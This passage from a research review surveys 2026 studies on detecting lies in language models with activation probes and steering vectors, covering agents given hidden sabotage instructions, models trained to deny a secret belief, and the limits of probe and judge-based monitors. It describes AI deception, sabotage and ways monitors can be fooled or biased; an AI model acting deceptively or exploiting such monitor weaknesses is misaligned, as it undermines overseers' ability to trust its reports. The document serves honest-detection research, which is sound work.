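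The last row of the table overstates what a company could achieve, because the researchers picked each winning probe after seeing its test results. To check how much of this was luck, they picked the winner using half of each test set, and it also came first on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. On artificial data for each type of deception, the probe designed for that type was among the best three in only 8 of 16 cases. Matching a probe to the expected type of lie helps, but knowing the type is not enough to identify the best probe.

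In August, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic's fellowship programme reported a more pessimistic result in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*. They collected about 200,000 examples in 12 settings where models contradicted what they had said without pressure. Using half of the types of lie, they trained Gemma-3 models to answer whether they had lied. The AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on these types but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on the others, barely better than asking a model without this training. The training transferred better between types of lie that were similar on the surface. Training on false claims of being unable to draw with text characters helped to detect deliberately bad chess, but training on factual lies didn't help with role-play.

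Combining more types of lie did not improve transfer, and most of the improvement came within the first 400 examples. Poor labels may be part of the reason. GPT-5 changed about 25% of the original labels when it reviewed them with full information. The team trained the detectors on the revised labels, but still found them hard to trust.

### More data with better labels

In October, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) got much better transfer in *Telling FIBS* with a different kind of training set, made up of 163,016 conversations from 28 sources. In nearly all of them, the conversation or common knowledge shows whether the assistant's last statement is false. For instance, an assistant knowingly gives a wrong answer, the user asks whether it answered accurately, and it replies "Yes". The researchers estimate that only 0.74% of the labels are wrong.

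They tested the probes on AI agents given an ordinary task and, in some runs, a hidden instruction to sabotage something. After each action, they inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They read the activations once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and used the difference between the probe's two scores. On the SHADE-Arena sabotage benchmark, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best language model that read only the agent's actions.

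The gap was much wider at a fixed false-alarm rate. At a 1% false-alarm rate on Qwen3.5-397B, one probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the sabotage steps than a monitor based on Kimi K3, a large open model. Hollinsworth and colleagues set each detector's threshold on the test episodes, so the absolute rates are somewhat optimistic for all the detectors.

Performance on SHADE-Arena was still improving when the training data had grown from 3,000 conversations to 153,000. This seems to contradict Hopkins and colleagues, who gained nothing from more variety. The two experiments differ in the accuracy of the labels, the number of sources and whether training changed the model itself, among other ways, and no experiment has separated these factors. The easiest thing for the company to try is creating reports that it already knows to be true or false, for example by disabling two tests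 itself, instead of asking the engineer to guess about difficult ones.

Some of the best probes combine many layers and tokens and have no single direction that an engineer could add to the activations. A company that insists on one direction for both monitoring and steering therefore can't use these probes as its monitor. On most of the larger models, averaging simple linear probes over layers did almost as well, but on Kimi K3 it had an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.98 for the more complex probes.

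### Lies that come from training

Models may also learn to lie during training, rather than lie because they are instructed to. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, UK AI Security Institute, June 2026) tested detectors on 13 models that the researchers had trained to have a secret and deny it. One model believes that the user is a woman and uses feminine French grammar, but claims not to know the user's gender. The researchers kept only denials where the model's written reasoning showed the belief.

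Their detector, the Did-You-Lie probe, is trained on conversations in which a model answers honestly, lies and then confesses, or lies and then denies it. The probe reads the activation at the model's "yes" or "no" when the model is asked whether it lied. The table compares median values for this probe and one built using Apollo Research's method.

| Probe | Balanced accuracy, instructed lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, trained lies |
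|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.75 |

On trained lies, the two probes ranked answers equally well but differed in accuracy at their thresholds. Cooney and colleagues set each threshold to flag 1% of ordinary answers, as a company might, and Apollo's probe then did little better than guessing. Someone who compared only AUROCs would have missed this. Cooney and colleagues also found that the code for Apollo's original experiment calculated the threshold incorrectly. Correcting the error lowered the share of lies caught at a 1% false alarm rate from at least 96% to 73.2%.

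A language model that read the written reasoning had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained lies, but the way the denials were selected favoured it. More varied instruction pairs from Natarajan and colleagues did not improve Apollo's probe on instructed lies.

Hollinsworth and colleagues later tested their larger data set on seven models of this kind and one of their own. The AUROC was above 0.90 for five of the eight. Asking the model about its honesty and comparing the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" did about as well, so these results don't show that a probe was necessary.

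### A steering vector needs a behavioural score

None of these results shows how pushing along a probe's direction would change a model's answers. Jayabahu tested this in a version of the game where the prompt told the model to deceive rivals. At one layer, the probe trained on both kinds of trial was the better lie detector but the weaker steering vector. On trials where the bit was 1, steering with it at different strengths moved the share of truthful answers between 37% and 52%, compared with 16% to 93% for the probe trained only on ally trials. Every trial got the same push, so the vectors may have steered the model toward answering "1" rather than toward the truth.

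People nevertheless use detection to decide how to steer. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) steered models at the layer where a probe had the highest AUROC, to make them admit which hints had influenced their answers. In Bajwa and Poesio's experiments, choosing the layer this way would have selected layer 20 for a direction that represents high-stakes situations, but steering had the largest effect in layers 6 to 10.

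Even a steering effect can be misleading if it is measured on something other than the text the model writes. Bajwa and Poesio measured how steering changed a model's verdict on whether a conversation was deceptive, and had another language model rate the answers the steered model wrote. In role-play scenarios, pushing towards deception along the mean difference clearly changed the verdict, but the ratings moved by at most 1.3 points on a scale from 1 to 10. For sycophancy, the two measures moved in opposite directions at one strength. The sycophancy rating jumped from about 1 to above 9, and the coherence rating fell sharply.

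A steering vector should therefore be scored on complete reports, with a limit on side effects, by a judge that the push can't bias. The monitor is unsuitable because a push changes its score directly, and the engineer is unsuitable because tone affects the engineer's verdict. The company's test logs are a better basis for judging, since they record what the model ran regardless of what it wrote in its report. Luikham found that vectors from spontaneous and instructed lies worked differently for different tasks, which is another reason to compare vectors by their effects instead of by the quality of their labels.

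### A procedure in two stages

A direction consists of thousands of numbers, which a few dozen checked reports can't determine precisely. Choosing between eight finished directions requires much less information. This suggests using the plentiful weak labels for the first task and the scarce trusted ones for the second:

1. Compute the class averages and the within-class covariance from all the reports the engineer labelled. Use them to calculate the mean difference and several regularised discriminants, at a few layers.
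2. Check a set of reports against the logs, making sure that it includes lies of several kinds. Choose the monitor that catches the most lies when 1% of honest reports raise an alert.
3. Let the model write new reports with each candidate steering vector, at strengths that cause the same side effect on unrelated text. Check these reports against the logs, and choose the vector that leaves the fewest false ones. Include days when the model ran every test, so that a vector that causes false confessions loses.
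4. Test both choices once more on reports that played no part in the selection.

Sadeghi and Becker, who had correct labels, chose λ on one set of examples and tested it on another. They accepted it only if it beat the mean difference by at least 10% and the 95% interval for the gain excluded zero. For truthfulness, the largest gain was 9.6%, so they kept the mean difference. A rule like this protects the company from replacing a simple vector because of a small or accidental improvement.

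The second stage can only choose from the directions the first stage supplies. In the tone example, testing on checked reports would select the discriminant over the mean difference, but both lean towards tone, and the truth direction isn't among the candidates. The company can add candidates from other sources, such as instruction pairs for the lies it expects or honest and false reports sampled from the same starting point, as Fayyazi and colleagues did.

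It could also discard unreliable labels before the first stage. *Trust Functions* (2026) trains a small network, on a different task with known answers, to predict when a weak teacher is right. Training a stronger model on the labels that passed this filter worked nearly as well as training on correct labels, even when the teacher solved fewer than 5% of the problems in a mathematics competition. It is unknown whether such a filter would detect an engineer's bias towards a pleasant tone.

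### Why not train on the trusted labels alone?

If the company has trusted labels, it might not need the weak ones. *Weaker Than You Think* (2023) found that many methods for learning from weak labels also used a validation set with trusted labels. On most data sets, training directly on that validation set worked better once it had more than 10 examples per class. *Stronger Than You Think* (2025) therefore counts weak labels as useful only if using them produces a better model than training on the trusted labels alone.

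In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) found that the answer depends on the budget. They assumed that a trusted label costs ten times as much as a weak one, and trained Llama-3-8B first on weak labels and then on trusted ones.

| Budget, in trusted labels | Best use |
|---|---|
| Up to 64 | Only weak labels |
| 256 to 512 | Mostly weak labels, then some trusted ones |
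| 1,024 or more | Only trusted labels |

These limits apply to training a whole model, and a larger model needed fewer labels. Computing a single direction may take even fewer. So one of the company's candidates should be a direction computed only from trusted reports, as long as the company evaluates it on other reports.

Confirmed lies will probably be the scarcest examples. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes with 1 to 10 positive examples of spam or dishonesty. Using all the available negative examples, rather than matching the number of positives, raised the average AUROC of the best probes by about 0.05. Adding spam examples written by a language model helped when it doubled the number of spam examples, but ten or twenty times as many made the probes worse, probably because they learned the language model's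 style. Tyagi and Heimersheim had too few positive examples to set any aside for choosing between probes. The company faces the same conflict, since it can't fairly test a direction on the lies used to compute that direction.

### The cost and limits of trusted labels

Comparing steering vectors takes more trusted labels than comparing monitors, because every candidate monitor can score the same checked reports, while each steering vector produces new reports to check. Testing eight vectors on 100 reports each means checking 800 reports, which would take more than 130 hours at ten minutes per report. A script that compares the reported test results with the log would make this practical, but many kinds of honesty can't be checked against a log.

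Choosing the best of several noisy results also exaggerates its quality. If all eight vectors produced 60% honest reports, the best would appear to produce about 67% in tests of this size. The final test on unused reports corrects the estimate, but it can't recover a better vector that was rejected because it scored low by chance.

If the company has to use an AI judge, it may select vectors that exploit the judge's weaknesses. GPT-5 was the most reliable of the five judges that Hopkins and colleagues compared with a human. It agreed with the human on all ten examples of sycophancy, but on only 70% of the misleading explanations and 60% of the lies in games. A different judge, or a person who doesn't know which reports come from a steered model, should check the selected vector.

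The company can use the logs to check whether a report is false, but not whether the model knew it was false. A vector chosen with them may therefore make the model more careful instead of more honest. Either improvement would help with the daily report, but the company couldn't assume that the same vector would stop the model from lying about something it understands well.
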